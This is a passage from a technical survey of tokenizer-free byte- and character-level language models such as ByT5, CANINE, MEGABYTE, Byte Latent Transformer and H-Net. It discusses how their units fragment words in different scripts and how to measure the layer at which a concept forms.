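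A further experiment makes the role of sequence length less clear. Xue and colleagues trained CharT5, which is the same size as ByT5-Large but reads whole characters from a list of 47,198. CharT5 splits a Hindi word into a third as many units as ByT5 does, yet it scored slightly lower on all three comparison tasks, such as 79.0% against 79.7% on XNLI. One explanation they offer is that longer sequences give a model more computation for text in non-Latin scripts. The delay hypothesis treats extra pieces as a burden, but each piece also passes through every layer, so a heavily fragmented word gets more processing than a word in one piece. The difference in scores is small, and they report only average scores for CharT5.

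ByT5's clearest advantage was on tasks about spelling and sound. One of these tasks, based on the Dakshina dataset of 12 South Asian languages, is to convert single words from Latin letters into the native script. The largest mT5 got 16.6% of characters wrong, and the largest ByT5 got 9.6%. ByT5 was also much less affected by unusual spelling. When Xue and colleagues gave each letter a random case in both training and test data, accuracy on XNLI fell by 25.7 points for mT5-Large and 1.5 for ByT5-Large. Random capitals make the tokenizer split familiar words into rare pieces, but they change only the bytes of the affected letters.

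However, ByT5 took about a third longer to train than mT5. It was also 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at inference on XNLI, where the input is a pair of sentences and the output is a single digit.

### CANINE: four characters to a unit

In *CANINE*, Clark, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the vocabulary without the extra computation that longer sequences require. Their model has only an encoder, so it can classify text or mark parts of it but cannot generate text. They compared it with a version of mBERT, an older subword encoder from Google, that they retrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

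CANINE reads Unicode code points, so पानी enters as four numbers and "water" as five. There are 1,114,112 possible code points, too many for a table with a row for each. CANINE instead uses hashing, in which a fixed arithmetic rule assigns each code point to one of about 16,000 rows. Different code points can land on the same row, so the model applies eight rules, each with its own table, and joins the eight short lists of numbers they produce into a single list of 768. Two characters are very unlikely to share a row in all eight tables, so each character in any script almost certainly gets its own representation. Together, the tables take no more memory than a vocabulary of 16,000 entries.

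A single attention layer then combines neighbouring characters within blocks of 128. Clark and colleagues chose this short range because they expect characters to combine into words locally. Next, a strided convolution, a small filter that moves along the text four characters at a time, produces one list of numbers at each step. This turns 2,048 characters into 512 units, which pass through a main stack of 12 layers. mBERT also has 512 positions and 12 layers. For tasks that need an answer for each character, the model copies each unit four times, joins each copy to its character's state from before the merging, and runs one more layer over the result.

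CANINE has two versions with different training tasks. CANINE-C predicts the missing characters one by one in shuffled order. CANINE-S predicts missing subwords, so it needs a tokenizer during training but not afterward. CANINE-S is a weaker test of what happens without a vocabulary, because a fixed list of subwords shaped what it learned.

Clark and colleagues tested both versions on two TyDi QA tasks: picking the passage in an article that answers a question, and finding the exact answer. On passage selection, mBERT scored 63.2, CANINE-S 66.0 and CANINE-C 65.7. On exact answers, the scores were 51.3, 52.5 and 53.0. CANINE has 127 million parameters, compared with mBERT's 179 million. Adding hashed sequences of up to four characters, so that the model could recognize common strings directly, raised CANINE-C's scores to 68.1 on passage selection and 57.0 on exact answers.

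The gains differed greatly between languages. In choosing the right passage, CANINE-S beat mBERT by 9.0 points in Swahili and 5.5 in Japanese, but by only 0.5 in Arabic and 0.1 in Korean, and it lost by 3.6 in English. One Swahili question clearly shows the harm from fragmentation. It asks who owns Chelsea football club, using the word *milikiwa* ("owned"), while the passage uses the related form *ikimilikiwa*. mBERT's tokenizer keeps the stem *milik* whole in the question but splits it in the passage, so the model has to reassemble the word before it can match the two.

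Removing the vocabulary did not produce these gains on its own. Clark and colleagues also trained a plain character model that merged no characters and was trained to predict single characters. It scored 59.5 and 43.7, well below mBERT, and trained about ten times more slowly. Training it to predict subwords instead brought it roughly level with mBERT. Merging characters in groups of four then made it about seven times faster and added about two points on both tasks. Clark and colleagues speculate that the deep layers work better with units closer to the size of a word. Removing the local attention layer lowered the scores by 1.4 points on one task and 2.9 on the other, and merging five or six characters instead of four lowered them by between 1.7 and 3.6. This evidence suggests that combining characters into word-like units before the main layers matters more than what the units are made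 of.

A fixed vocabulary also stores words, and removing it can make a model worse at finding names. On this task in four European languages, CANINE-C scored 74.0 and mBERT 87.8. CANINE-C tended to miss rare names that mBERT seemed to have memorized, such as "JCPenney". Adding the hashed character sequences raised its score to 86.7. In ten African languages, that version averaged 76.8 against 72.4 for mBERT. This lead comes entirely from Amharic, where mBERT scored zero because its vocabulary had no entries for the script, while CANINE scored 50.0 without having seen Amharic in pretraining. Over the other nine languages, mBERT is slightly ahead, at 80.5 to 79.7.

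### The case for keeping subwords

Sun, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Tokenizer-free Multilingual Pretrained Models* that these results had excited them until they tried to use the models. They compared mBERT, CANINE and the smallest versions of mT5 and ByT5 on XNLI, TyDi QA and named entity recognition. They fine-tuned each model on examples in all the languages, in one language at a time, or in English only. They also measured memory use and speed.

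Sun and colleagues concluded that mBERT might be the most practical choice. It was the most accurate model in almost every setting, except for zero-shot XNLI, where ByT5 averaged 67.2% and mBERT 65.4%. It also needed fewer labelled examples. CANINE's accuracy fell sharply when it had less task data to learn from, and they suggest this is because a character model has to learn to combine characters into meaningful units as well. mBERT ran fast and used little memory. CANINE came close to it on both, but ByT5 used much more memory, especially on the long passages of TyDi QA.

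This is a fair case for practical use in 2022, but a weak case against byte models in general. mBERT differs from mT5 and ByT5 in training text and architecture as well as units. In the matched pair, ByT5 did better than mT5 on most tasks and settings, and Sun and colleagues think its deeper encoder may be part of the reason. They also say that they tested only small models on three tasks, which did not include translation or summarization. The speed results also depend on the set-up. Sun and colleagues found ByT5 faster than mT5 on XNLI, where Xue and colleagues had found it more than six times slower. Sun and colleagues timed one English example at a time on a single graphics chip, while Xue and colleagues measured how many examples per second a large group of Google's chips could process.

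When trained on only English examples of XNLI, ByT5-Small beat mT5-Small by much more in languages with Latin script than in others. Its average lead was 9.7 points in the six Latin-script languages other than English (German, Spanish, French, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese) and 0.5 points in the eight languages with other scripts. It was behind in Hindi, Urdu and Thai. When the models had training examples in the test language, ByT5 led by 3.8 points in the Latin-script languages and 3.3 in the others.

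So, relative to mT5, the small byte model learned the task about as well in any script, but it transferred what it had learned in English mainly to languages that use the same letters. This fits what Ziegler and colleagues found in much smaller networks, so a byte model's strong average on a zero-shot test may partly reflect shared spelling. The evidence comes only from one task and the smallest models, and Xue and colleagues found no robust trend by script in models four times the size.

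### MEGABYTE: patches of eight bytes

In *MEGABYTE*, Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023) instead wanted a model that could read a million bytes or more, such as a book, an image or a sound recording. They cut the input into fixed-length patches, eight bytes each for text.

The model first turns each byte into a list of numbers and joins the eight lists of a patch end to end. A large network, the global model, then processes the sequence of patches, attending only to earlier ones. Its output at each patch goes to a small network, the local model, which predicts the eight bytes of the next patch one at a time. The local model is necessary because the bytes depend on each other. If a model gives "cat" and "dog" equal probability but predicts the three letters independently, it also gives some probability to "cag" and "dot". Yu and colleagues think a small network is enough, since most bytes are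 easy to predict once the first few letters of a word are known.

The saving in attention comes from splitting one long sequence into two short ones. In a standard model, the cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length *T*. With patches of length *P*, the global model has *T*/*P* positions and costs about *T*²/*P*². The local model processes *T*/*P* patches at a cost of *P*² each, which comes to *TP*. The total is

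*T*²/*P*² + *TP*.

For 8,192 bytes and patches of eight, this is about 1.1 million operations instead of 67 million. If *P* is the cube root of *T*, both terms equal *T*^(4/3). In large models, however, most of the computation goes into the MLPs rather than attention. The saving in the MLPs is roughly a factor of *P*, because the large network runs once per patch instead of once per byte.

Yu and colleagues trained MEGABYTE and a standard byte-level model on five types of text, using the same amount of computation and the same 80 billion bytes of each type. MEGABYTE had the lower loss on all five, for example 1.000 bits per byte against 1.057 on old English books. Yu and colleagues also call it competitive with subword models. On those books its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each word, was 36.4. The four subword models they compared it with scored between 26.5 and 36.3,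 so MEGABYTE was slightly worse than the weakest of them. Yu and colleagues warn that the models in this second comparison differed in computation and tuning.

The MEGABYTE paper has no multilingual evaluation. Its text data are English books, web stories, scientific papers and computer code, so it contains no evidence about how fixed patches work for languages with longer encodings.

In a later, stricter test of the same design, Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (*Scratchpad Patching*, 2026) trained models of about two billion parameters on the same 400 billion bytes. On eight multiple-choice tests, a subword model averaged 55.9%, a pure byte model 54.1%, and models with patches of 4, 8 and 16 bytes 52.9%, 52.2% and 48.0%. They attribute the patched models' lower scores to what they call patch lag. The main layers process a patch only when it is complete, so every prediction inside the patch,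 except the one at its last byte, relies on a summary that stops at the previous patch. When they let the main layers also run part-way through a patch, wherever the next byte was hard to predict, the 16-byte model rose to 54.2%. All eight tests are in English, so these scores do not measure how fixed patches affect other languages.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, compared a more closely matched pair of models. Both have the same stack of 26 main layers and learned from the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, but one reads patches of four bytes and the other reads subwords from a vocabulary of 8,000. The subword model's loss was 4.9% lower on ordinary text, 6.1% lower on mathematics and 9.3% lower on code. When they scored the subword model on passages longer than those it had trained on, its loss on code rose from 0.600 to 0.843 bits per byte,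 which made the byte model appear better. They trained one model of each kind, at a single size of about 350 million parameters.

### Where the cuts fall in "water" and पानी

Fixed units ignore word boundaries, so the number of units a word touches depends on where it starts. If a word has *n* bytes or characters, the units have length *P*, and every starting position is equally likely, then the word touches 1 + (*n* − 1)/*P* units on average. For the four words for "water", this gives:

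| Model and unit | water (English) | вода (Russian) | 水 (Chinese) | पानी (Hindi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, one byte | 5 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| CANINE, four characters | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| MEGABYTE, eight bytes | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

ByT5 never puts two words into one unit, but its main layers have to assemble every word from scratch.

CANINE treats the words almost equally, with a slight advantage for the Hindi word. Its four code points can fit exactly into one unit, while "water" always needs two, such as "wate" and "r" plus the next three characters. These splits also separate the letters only partly, because the local attention layer passes information between them before they are merged. In Chinese, CANINE has the opposite problem. A unit that holds 水 also holds three other characters, which often belong to other words. Clark and colleagues recognize that one unit may span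 several words, which makes it hard to tell at which layer any one of them forms.

In MEGABYTE, the cuts are harder and fall unevenly. "Water" fits inside one eight-byte patch from half of the possible starting positions. If it starts at the beginning of a patch, the patch also holds the next three bytes, as in "water is". The Hindi word is longer than a patch, so it always takes at least two. If it starts at the beginning of a patch, the first patch holds प, the vowel sign ा and the bytes E0 A4, which begin 64 different Devanagari codes, and the byte that identifies न starts the next patch. In an unbroken run of three-byte characters, two out of three patch boundaries fall inside a character.

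MEGABYTE's standard design does not join these pieces before the global model, so the global model's first layers have to. In the table, the Hindi word has 1.6 times as many pieces as the English one, compared with 2.4 times in ByT5. Fixed patches should therefore shrink the gap between the two languages without closing it. The ratio moves back towards the raw-byte ratio as words get longer.

Patches also create a problem that subword tokenizers largely avoid. The model concatenates the byte embeddings in each patch, so the same letter goes into a different part of the patch's embedding depending on its position. Yu and colleagues note that the model may have to relearn the meaning of a word at each offset. They tried adding convolution layers, which treat a letter the same way wherever it stands, before dividing the text into patches. On scientific papers the loss was 0.6871 bits per byte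 with or without these layers. They did not try this on any script with three-byte characters, where a shift of one byte also changes which characters a boundary splits. To find the layer at which MEGABYTE forms the concept of water, a researcher would have to place each word at all eight offsets and measure them separately, because averaging over the offsets could make the concept appear to form later than it does at the best offset.

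## Models that choose their own units: Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net and MrT5

Fixed-size patches cut "water" and पानी after a set number of bytes. Newer byte models place their cuts based on the text. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, H-Net learns where to cut while it learns to predict text, and MrT5 deletes positions partway through the network. None of them has a fixed vocabulary, but the number of pieces per word that reach the main layers can still differ between languages, much as it does with a tokenizer.

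### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

A large network isn't needed for bytes that a small one can predict. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about who composed *The Magic Flute*. The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. The paper's model therefore runs its main layers once per patch, and starts a new patch wherever the next byte becomes hard to predict.

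To find these places, Pagnoni and colleagues train a separate, small byte-level model on the same mixture of text. It has 100 million parameters and 14 layers, and it looks back over 512 bytes. At each position *i*, it gives a probability to each of the 256 values *v* that the byte *x*ᵢ could take. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

H(*x*ᵢ) = −Σ *p*(*x*ᵢ = *v* | earlier bytes) log *p*(*x*ᵢ = *v* | earlier bytes),

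where the sum runs over all 256 values. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 bits when one value is certain, 1 bit when two values are equally likely, and 8 bits when all of them are.

In the simplest version, the byte *x*ᵢ starts a new patch whenever H(*x*ᵢ) exceeds a threshold θ. Pagnoni and colleagues set θ so that patches in the training text average a chosen length, such as 4.5, 6 or 8 bytes. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin", the entropy exceeds θ at the "G" and the first "e". "G" becomes a patch by itself, and "eorge R.R. Martin" becomes the next one, because the bytes after "Ge" are easy to predict.

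The largest Byte Latent Transformer training run started a new patch wherever the entropy rose by more than a set amount from one byte to the next, instead of wherever it exceeded a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold gave longer and longer patches in repetitive text, such as multiple-choice questions, because that text gets more predictable as it goes on.

Under either rule, the same word can be one patch in a familiar phrase and several in an unfamiliar one. To find the layer where the word's concept forms, a researcher would have to check which patches hold the word in each sentence.

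In scripts with three-byte characters, entropy patching would often cut through the middle of a character. The first two bytes of a Devanagari character are easy to predict, so most of the uncertainty is in the third. A cut before every uncertain byte would divide पानी into AA E0 A4, BE E0 A4, A8 E0 A5 and a last patch that starts with 80. Each patch before the last would hold the informative byte of one code point and the first two bytes of the next. Kim's boundary predictors struggled with Hindi when they had access to only one byte ahead. The entropy model has access to none, because the same rule has to work during generation, when the next byte does not exist yet.

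SpaceByte, a 2024 model by Kevin Slagle, uses a simpler method and cuts at spaces. Patches then average about 6 bytes in English, and Pagnoni and colleagues found the results very close to those of entropy patching. However, the rule counts every byte as a space unless it is a Latin letter, a digit or a UTF-8 continuation byte. The first byte of every Devanagari, Chinese or Cyrillic character therefore counts as a space, so nearly every character in these scripts starts a new patch. The English word "water" is one patch, while its Hindi and Russian equivalents, पानी and вода, are about four each.

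### From bytes to patches and back

Before any layer runs, the Byte Latent Transformer gives each byte information about the bytes before it. It does this by adding learned vectors to the byte's own vector, one for each string of three to eight bytes ending at that byte. As in CANINE, hashing assigns each string to a row in a table of these vectors, so the strings don't need to be listed in advance. The tables have a fixed size, about 500,000 rows.

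The tables act partly as a vocabulary, and their eight-byte limit favours languages whose words take few bytes to encode. "Water" is five bytes long, so at the final "r" the table for five-byte strings can supply a vector for the whole word. 水 takes three bytes and вода takes eight, so they fit too. पानी takes twelve, so no single row covers it and the layers above have to combine at least two rows. The tables do help when a patch boundary splits a Devanagari character, because the three-byte string ending at the character's last byte is still the whole character.

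A local encoder then turns bytes into patches. In its transformer layer, each byte attends to a window of earlier bytes, including bytes in earlier patches. A cross-attention layer, in which one set of positions reads from another, then builds one vector per patch from that patch's bytes. The global model, which does most of the computation, processes these vectors in sequence. Finally, a local decoder uses cross-attention to let bytes read from patches, and predicts one byte at a time. As in MEGABYTE, the bytes inside an unfinished patch can use only the global model's output for the previous patch.

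Pagnoni and colleagues tested these parts on models with a billion parameters. The largest hash tables lowered the loss from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte. With hash tables, one encoder layer and nine decoder layers gave a loss of 0.822, while five of each gave 0.844. Table lookups and a single layer are therefore enough processing before the global model for good predictions. Busigin and Pinter found that the subword models with the same kind of position encoding took one to five layers to assemble English words split into two pieces. If a word needs more assembly than the local encoder can do, the first global layers have to finish it.

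*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) changes the units on the output side. Its fastest version still gives the global model the same entropy-based patches, but its decoder writes a fixed-length block of bytes in parallel. A block of a given length holds about a third as many Hindi characters as English ones.

### Translation with and without the tokenizer

Pagnoni and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models on the same data, a Byte Latent Transformer and a subword model with Llama 3's tokenizer. The byte model averaged 61.1 on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and coding, and the subword model averaged 60.0. Patches and tokens were about equally long on the training text (4.5 and 4.4 bytes), but the researchers lowered the entropy threshold for the tests, which produced more patches and improved the byte model's scores.

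They then tested translation between English and 27 other languages. The table shows some of the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Language | Into English, subword model | Into English, byte model | From English, subword model | From English, byte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 41.3 | 42.0 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
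| Hindi | 20.7 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Thai | 17.9 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Khmer | 4.4 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Odia | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Average of all 27 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

The byte model translated 20 of the 21 languages with less data into English better than the subword model did, and it tied on Somali. The largest gains were in Bengali, Georgian, Khmer and Armenian, whose scripts have long encodings. This is what one would expect if the tokenizer had been breaking up their words.

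The results are more mixed for the six widely used languages. Pagnoni and colleagues describe the byte model as comparable or slightly better on these, which is true of translation into English. When translating from English, it scored higher in German and Italian but lower in Arabic, Hindi, Thai and, by 4.7 points, Vietnamese. The gains in translation into English are more relevant to shared concepts, since that direction mostly tests how well a model understands the foreign text. But the scores still measure only finished translations, and most of those for languages with little data are too low for the output to be usable. They also don't separate the effect of dropping the vocabulary from that of the hash tables and local layers.

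### Patches in a language that the entropy model has rarely seen

Entropy patching could bring fragmentation back. The small model is trained on the same mixture as the main one, so it sees little text in languages that are rare in that mixture. If its predictions in those languages are less certain, more bytes will exceed the entropy threshold and patches will be shorter. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Alibaba's Qwen models to Kazakh with a byte-level component, likewise describes rare characters as getting their own patches.

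If a share *q* of a language's bytes exceeds the threshold, its patches average 1/*q* bytes, so an average of 4.5 bytes means that about 22% of bytes start a patch. Suppose patches average 4.5 bytes in 99% of the text and three bytes in a language that makes up the other 1%. The overall average falls from 4.5 to 4.48 bytes, so developers who set the threshold by the average would not notice the shorter patches.

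For Hindi or Odia, a plausible worst case is one patch per code point, because the first two bytes of each character stay predictable even in a language with little data. English patches of 4.5 bytes give 0.22 patches per code point, so Hindi or Odia would need about 4.5 times as many patches per code point as English. By Kim's figures for Brahmic scripts, that is less fragmentation than with Qwen3's tokenizer (6.1 times) but more than with raw bytes (2.7 times).

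However, entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and a prediction can be both confident and wrong. If an entropy model always completed an unfamiliar Chinese character as the same emoji, like the model in *Beyond Perplexity*, its entropy there would be low and the patch would be longer. A rare language would then get too few patches, and the global model would run least often on the hardest text.

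The largest model's rule instead compares each byte's entropy with that of the byte before it, so it would not cut a language more often just because the language is uniformly hard to predict. But in three-byte scripts, entropy can jump from almost nothing at the second byte to a high value at the third, and the rule would cut there.

A single threshold produces patches of very different lengths on different kinds of text. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with entropy patching whose patches averaged 6.4 bytes on a held-out sample of the training mixture. On two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, its patches averaged 9.1 and 11.8 bytes. These differences are between kinds of text, not languages. Pagnoni and colleagues give their averages for the whole training mixture, so those averages cannot show whether Odia gets shorter patches than English.

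### Boundaries that the model learns

Entropy patching depends on a second model trained beforehand. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) built H-Net to learn the boundaries of its units, which they call chunks, together with the rest of the model.

An encoder of four layers first reads the bytes. These are Mamba-2 layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text instead of attending to all earlier positions. At each byte *t*, H-Net then compares the encoder's state with its state at the previous byte:

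*p*ₜ = ½ (1 − cos(*q*ₜ, *k*ₜ₋₁)),

where *q*ₜ and *k*ₜ₋₁ are learned transformations of the two states, and cos is their cosine similarity. If they point the same way, *p*ₜ is 0, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 1. A boundary falls wherever *p*ₜ is at least 0.5. The reasoning is that neighbouring states should differ most where the context changes, for example between two words.

H-Net passes its main network only the states at chunk boundaries. In English, most boundaries fell at spaces, so the main network mostly receives states from the ends of words, after the encoder has read all their letters.

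Training adjusts a network in small steps, which is difficult when a boundary is either present or absent. Hwang and colleagues solve this by blending the main network's output for each chunk with its output for the previous chunk, in proportion to *p*ₜ. An uncertain boundary then has a partial effect, so training can strengthen or weaken it gradually. When they removed the blending, chunk lengths fluctuated throughout training and the loss rose substantially.

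Left alone, the model might keep almost every byte or almost none, so Hwang and colleagues add a penalty called the ratio loss:

*L* = *N*/(*N* − 1) × [(*N* − 1)*FG* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *G*)].

*F* is the fraction of positions that the model keeps, *G* is the average of *p*ₜ, and *N* is the target number of bytes per chunk. If *F* and *G* are equal, the penalty is lowest when both are 1/*N*.

Because this target is in bytes, it could cause problems in a multilingual model. If a multilingual H-Net met the same target in Hindi and English, a Hindi sentence would have 2.59 times as many chunks as its English version, the same ratio that Ziegler and colleagues found for bytes. That is lower than the ratio of more than four with Qwen3's tokenizer, but English words would still reach the main network in fewer pieces than Hindi words.

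H-Net follows its target chunk length loosely, because the penalty for missing it has a weight of only 0.03 in the total loss. With a target of 6 bytes, its English chunks averaged 4.7 or 4.8 bytes. In a two-stage version, which groups the first chunks into larger ones, the target was 9 bytes and the average was about 7. The second stage often joined words that belong together, like "the backbone" and "such as".

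In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) raise the target chunk length from 5.0 to 6.5 bytes during training, so the model learns on shorter chunks first. They trained only on English, and a higher byte target would not by itself bring languages closer together.

### H-Net on Chinese

Hwang and colleagues trained separate models on the same amount of Chinese web text, with about the same amount of computation for each. All were scaled to match a subword model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the table, XWinograd tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, and character counts are based on three bytes per character.

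| Model | Bytes per unit | Chinese characters per unit | Main layers | Loss (bits per byte) | XWinograd, Chinese (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword (Llama 3's tokenizer) | 3.62 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.7404 | 59.9 |
| H-Net that cuts at space-like bytes | 3.38 | 1.1 | 19 | 0.7478 | 62.9 |
| H-Net with two learned stages | 5.81 | 1.9 | 30 | 0.7032 | 66.3 |

Cuts at space-like bytes fall at almost every Chinese character, as the definition implies. H-Net learned chunks nearly two characters long, about the length of many Chinese words, without any spaces to mark word boundaries.

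H-Net's better scores may not come from its boundaries alone. Its longer chunks mean fewer runs of the main network, so with the same computation it could use 30 main layers, while the subword model could use only 15. In English, the difference in layers was much smaller (27 and 24), and so was H-Net's lead (0.715 bits per byte against 0.730). The subword model also used a general multilingual tokenizer, and one built for Chinese might have done better.

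H-Net is one of the few byte models whose units have been measured in two languages. Under the same target, its chunks averaged 5.81 bytes in Chinese and 6.9 in English. Hwang and colleagues claim that H-Net can keep to a target ratio on any data, but these results and their 7.23 bytes for computer code show that it follows the target less closely than that.

Since a Chinese sentence takes about 0.94 times as many bytes as its English equivalent, H-Net would use roughly 1.12 times as many chunks for it. By the same estimate, Llama 3's tokenizer would use 1.14 times as many tokens. Chinese was therefore only slightly fragmented to begin with, and the experiment provides little evidence about Odia or Burmese. The English and Chinese models were also trained separately, so neither had to find boundaries in a language that was rare in its training data.

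### H-Net++ and Persian morphemes

Persian is a harder test of learned boundaries because writers join endings and compounds inconsistently. Writers sometimes separate the parts with the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that stops two letters from connecting. In *H-NET++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) adapted H-Net to Persian by adding an attention layer that connects the chunks, special handling for the non-joiner, and variables that represent a document's overall style. They trained the model on about 1.4 billion tokens of news, literature, encyclopedia articles and other text.

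To check the boundaries, they marked the morphemes by hand in 2,000 sentences. They then scored each model's boundaries against these by F1.

| Model | Boundary F1 | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| H-Net++ | 73.8 | 1.183 |
| H-Net | 68.4 | 1.256 |
| ByT5, trained on Persian | 52.3 | 1.425 |
| MEGABYTE, trained on Persian | 31.2 | 1.398 |

A subword tokenizer with 32,000 entries splits *mi-nevisam* ("I write") into four pieces, "mi", "n", "evi" and "sam", while H-Net++ splits it into two, "mi-" and "nevisam". The tokenizer splits *daneshgah* ("university") into two pieces, and H-Net++ keeps it whole. Both split *ketab-hayam* ("my books") into three pieces, but one of the cuts is in a different place.

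H-Net++ is trained with a loss term that rewards boundaries matching those of a rule-based program for analysing Persian words, so the abstract's claim that it finds morphemes "without explicit supervision" is not quite right. The original H-Net has no such term and still scored 68.4, so most of the agreement with morphemes seems to come from learning to predict text. The program may account for some of the remaining 5.4 points. H-Net++ also reads the text in both directions when it places boundaries, so it can use later bytes that a model generating text would not have.

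The two lower scores come from weak baselines. ByT5 never groups bytes, so it is unclear what counts as a boundary in it. The MEGABYTE baseline uses patches of 256 bytes instead of eight, and its F1 of 31.2 is hard to explain. Even if every cut were correct, that score would require finding at least 18% of the boundaries. With one cut every 256 bytes, the text could then have at most one marked boundary per 47 bytes, or roughly two dozen Persian letters. The scoring may have counted something other than exact matches.

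H-Net and H-Net++ place boundaries near the edges of morphemes much of the time, so their main layers often receive whole stems and endings. Those layers should therefore have less work to do in combining fragments into words. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama measured boundary placement and scores on Persian tasks, but neither measurement shows at which layer a word's meaning forms.

### Deleting positions in MrT5

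A model can also shorten its input without drawing boundaries. *MrT5* (2024) describes a version of ByT5 whose encoder reads every byte up to a fixed early layer. A learned gate then scores each position and deletes some of them, and the later layers run only on the rest. This need not lose much information, because attention in the early layers can already have copied a deleted byte's information to a neighbour that remains.

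When the training data cover several languages, the gate learns a different deletion rate for each. This matters for fairness between languages, because if the gate deleted the same share in every language, पानी would still have 2.4 times as many positions as "water". The first two bytes of each Devanagari character are nearly redundant, and a gate that removed only those would reduce पानी from twelve positions to four, one fewer than the five letters of "water".

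Such a gate would equalize the number of positions in the later layers. The early layers would still process all twelve bytes, and they would have to gather information from the positions that the gate will delete. Part of the assembly would therefore have to finish by the same layer in every language. A study of where concepts form in MrT5 would need to compare layers before and after the gate and identify which byte of each word the gate kept.

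### Comparing the units on 200 languages

Most of these models differ in more than their units, which makes their published scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt four ways of forming patches (fixed lengths, cuts at space-like bytes, entropy-based cuts and H-Net's learned boundaries) in a shared design with 16 global layers. They compared these with a pure byte model and a subword model, training on English web pages, code and mathematics.

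On the eight English tests, the subword model averaged 55.9%, compared with 55.4% for H-Net's boundaries, 54.5% for cuts at spaces and 53.2% for entropy patching. Zheng and colleagues then added their scratchpads, which run the global layers extra times part-way through a patch. With scratchpads, H-Net's boundaries averaged 55.5%, cuts at spaces 56.2%, entropy patching 55.3% and fixed four-byte patches 56.2%. They conclude that where the boundaries fall may matter less than how much computation the hard bytes get, and they suspect that attention in the global layers blurs the boundaries anyway. If so, the global layers can repair a badly cut word, but the repair may take some of those layers, which the final test scores would not show.

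The multilingual comparison ranked the models within each of 200 languages by their loss on FLORES-200. Ranking within a language avoids the usual problem with bits per byte, because all the models predict the same bytes. The pure byte model had the best average rank and was the most consistent. The subword model did poorly on average, although it had beaten the byte model on the English tests. Scratchpads moved every kind of patch model closer to the byte model.

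Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that the order reflects biases of each kind of unit, tied to scripts and morphology. An average over 200 languages cannot separate the effects of script from those of morphology.

Another possible explanation is that almost all of the training text was English or code, and the subword tokenizer came from a sample of the same text. In a language like Odia, the subword model would have to use tokens it had rarely or never seen in training, while the byte model has only 256 values to learn. The patch models have a further disadvantage in unfamiliar languages because more of the bytes are hard to predict, and patch lag affects those bytes most. The scratchpads reduce this lag.

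The byte model splits words into the most pieces and still predicts unfamiliar languages best, so splitting a word into many pieces does not by itself make prediction worse when every piece passes through all the layers. This does not rule out the delay hypothesis, because the splitting might still delay the word's concept by several layers without affecting the loss. Zheng and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their ranking does not show how large the differences between models are.

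## Measuring the layer at which a concept forms in a byte model

A model's loss depends only on its final output, so it cannot show at which layer a word's meaning forms. To find that layer, researchers have to read or change the model's internal states. Most of their methods come from work on subword models, and some need a vocabulary that contains whole words, which a byte model lacks.

### Formation layer, relative depth and the gap to English

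To put a number on a word's formation layer, a researcher has to choose a way of reading the concept, a position in the word at which to read it, and a score that counts as reliable. If *S*(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ and τ is the threshold, the formation layer is the smallest ℓ for which *S*(ℓ) ≥ τ. In a model with *L* layers, the relative depth is *d* = ℓ/*L*, and the gap between a language and English is

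gap = *d*(language) − *d*(English).

The choice of alignment threshold can change the layer at which a concept appears to form. Von Rad and colleagues used a threshold of 0.90 for English and German, but a better vocabulary raised alignment mostly in layers 0 to 8, before any of their English-German models had reached 0.90. A threshold of 0.50 might have shown a larger or smaller shift between tokenizers, so reporting alignment at every layer is safer.

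In a hypothetical example, a subword model with 24 layers and a byte model with 36 both learn the concept "water". A researcher finds the layer where it forms in English and in Telugu, a southern Indian language whose letters take three bytes each.

| Invented example | English | Telugu | Gap in relative depth | Layers left after formation (English / Telugu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model, 24 layers | layer 6 (0.25) | layer 12 (0.50) | 0.25 | 18 / 12 |
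| Byte model, 36 layers | layer 15 (0.42) | layer 18 (0.50) | 0.08 | 21 / 18 |

The gap between English and Telugu is two thirds smaller in the byte model, but only because the concept forms later in English. In Telugu, it forms halfway up both models.

"Equalized" could instead mean that the model has as many layers left to use a concept in Telugu as in English. The difference in layers left falls from six in the subword model to three in the byte model, and Telugu gains six layers. But that gain comes from the byte model being deeper, and a 36-layer subword model might have produced the same gain. A fair comparison therefore needs two models with the same number of layers.

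Forming concepts at the same depth might also not make a model equally good in both languages. When von Rad and colleagues improved the vocabulary, alignment rose substantially, but the benefit of training on a second language, averaged over the language pairs, stayed within half a percentage point of the same value under all four tokenizers.

### The logit lens

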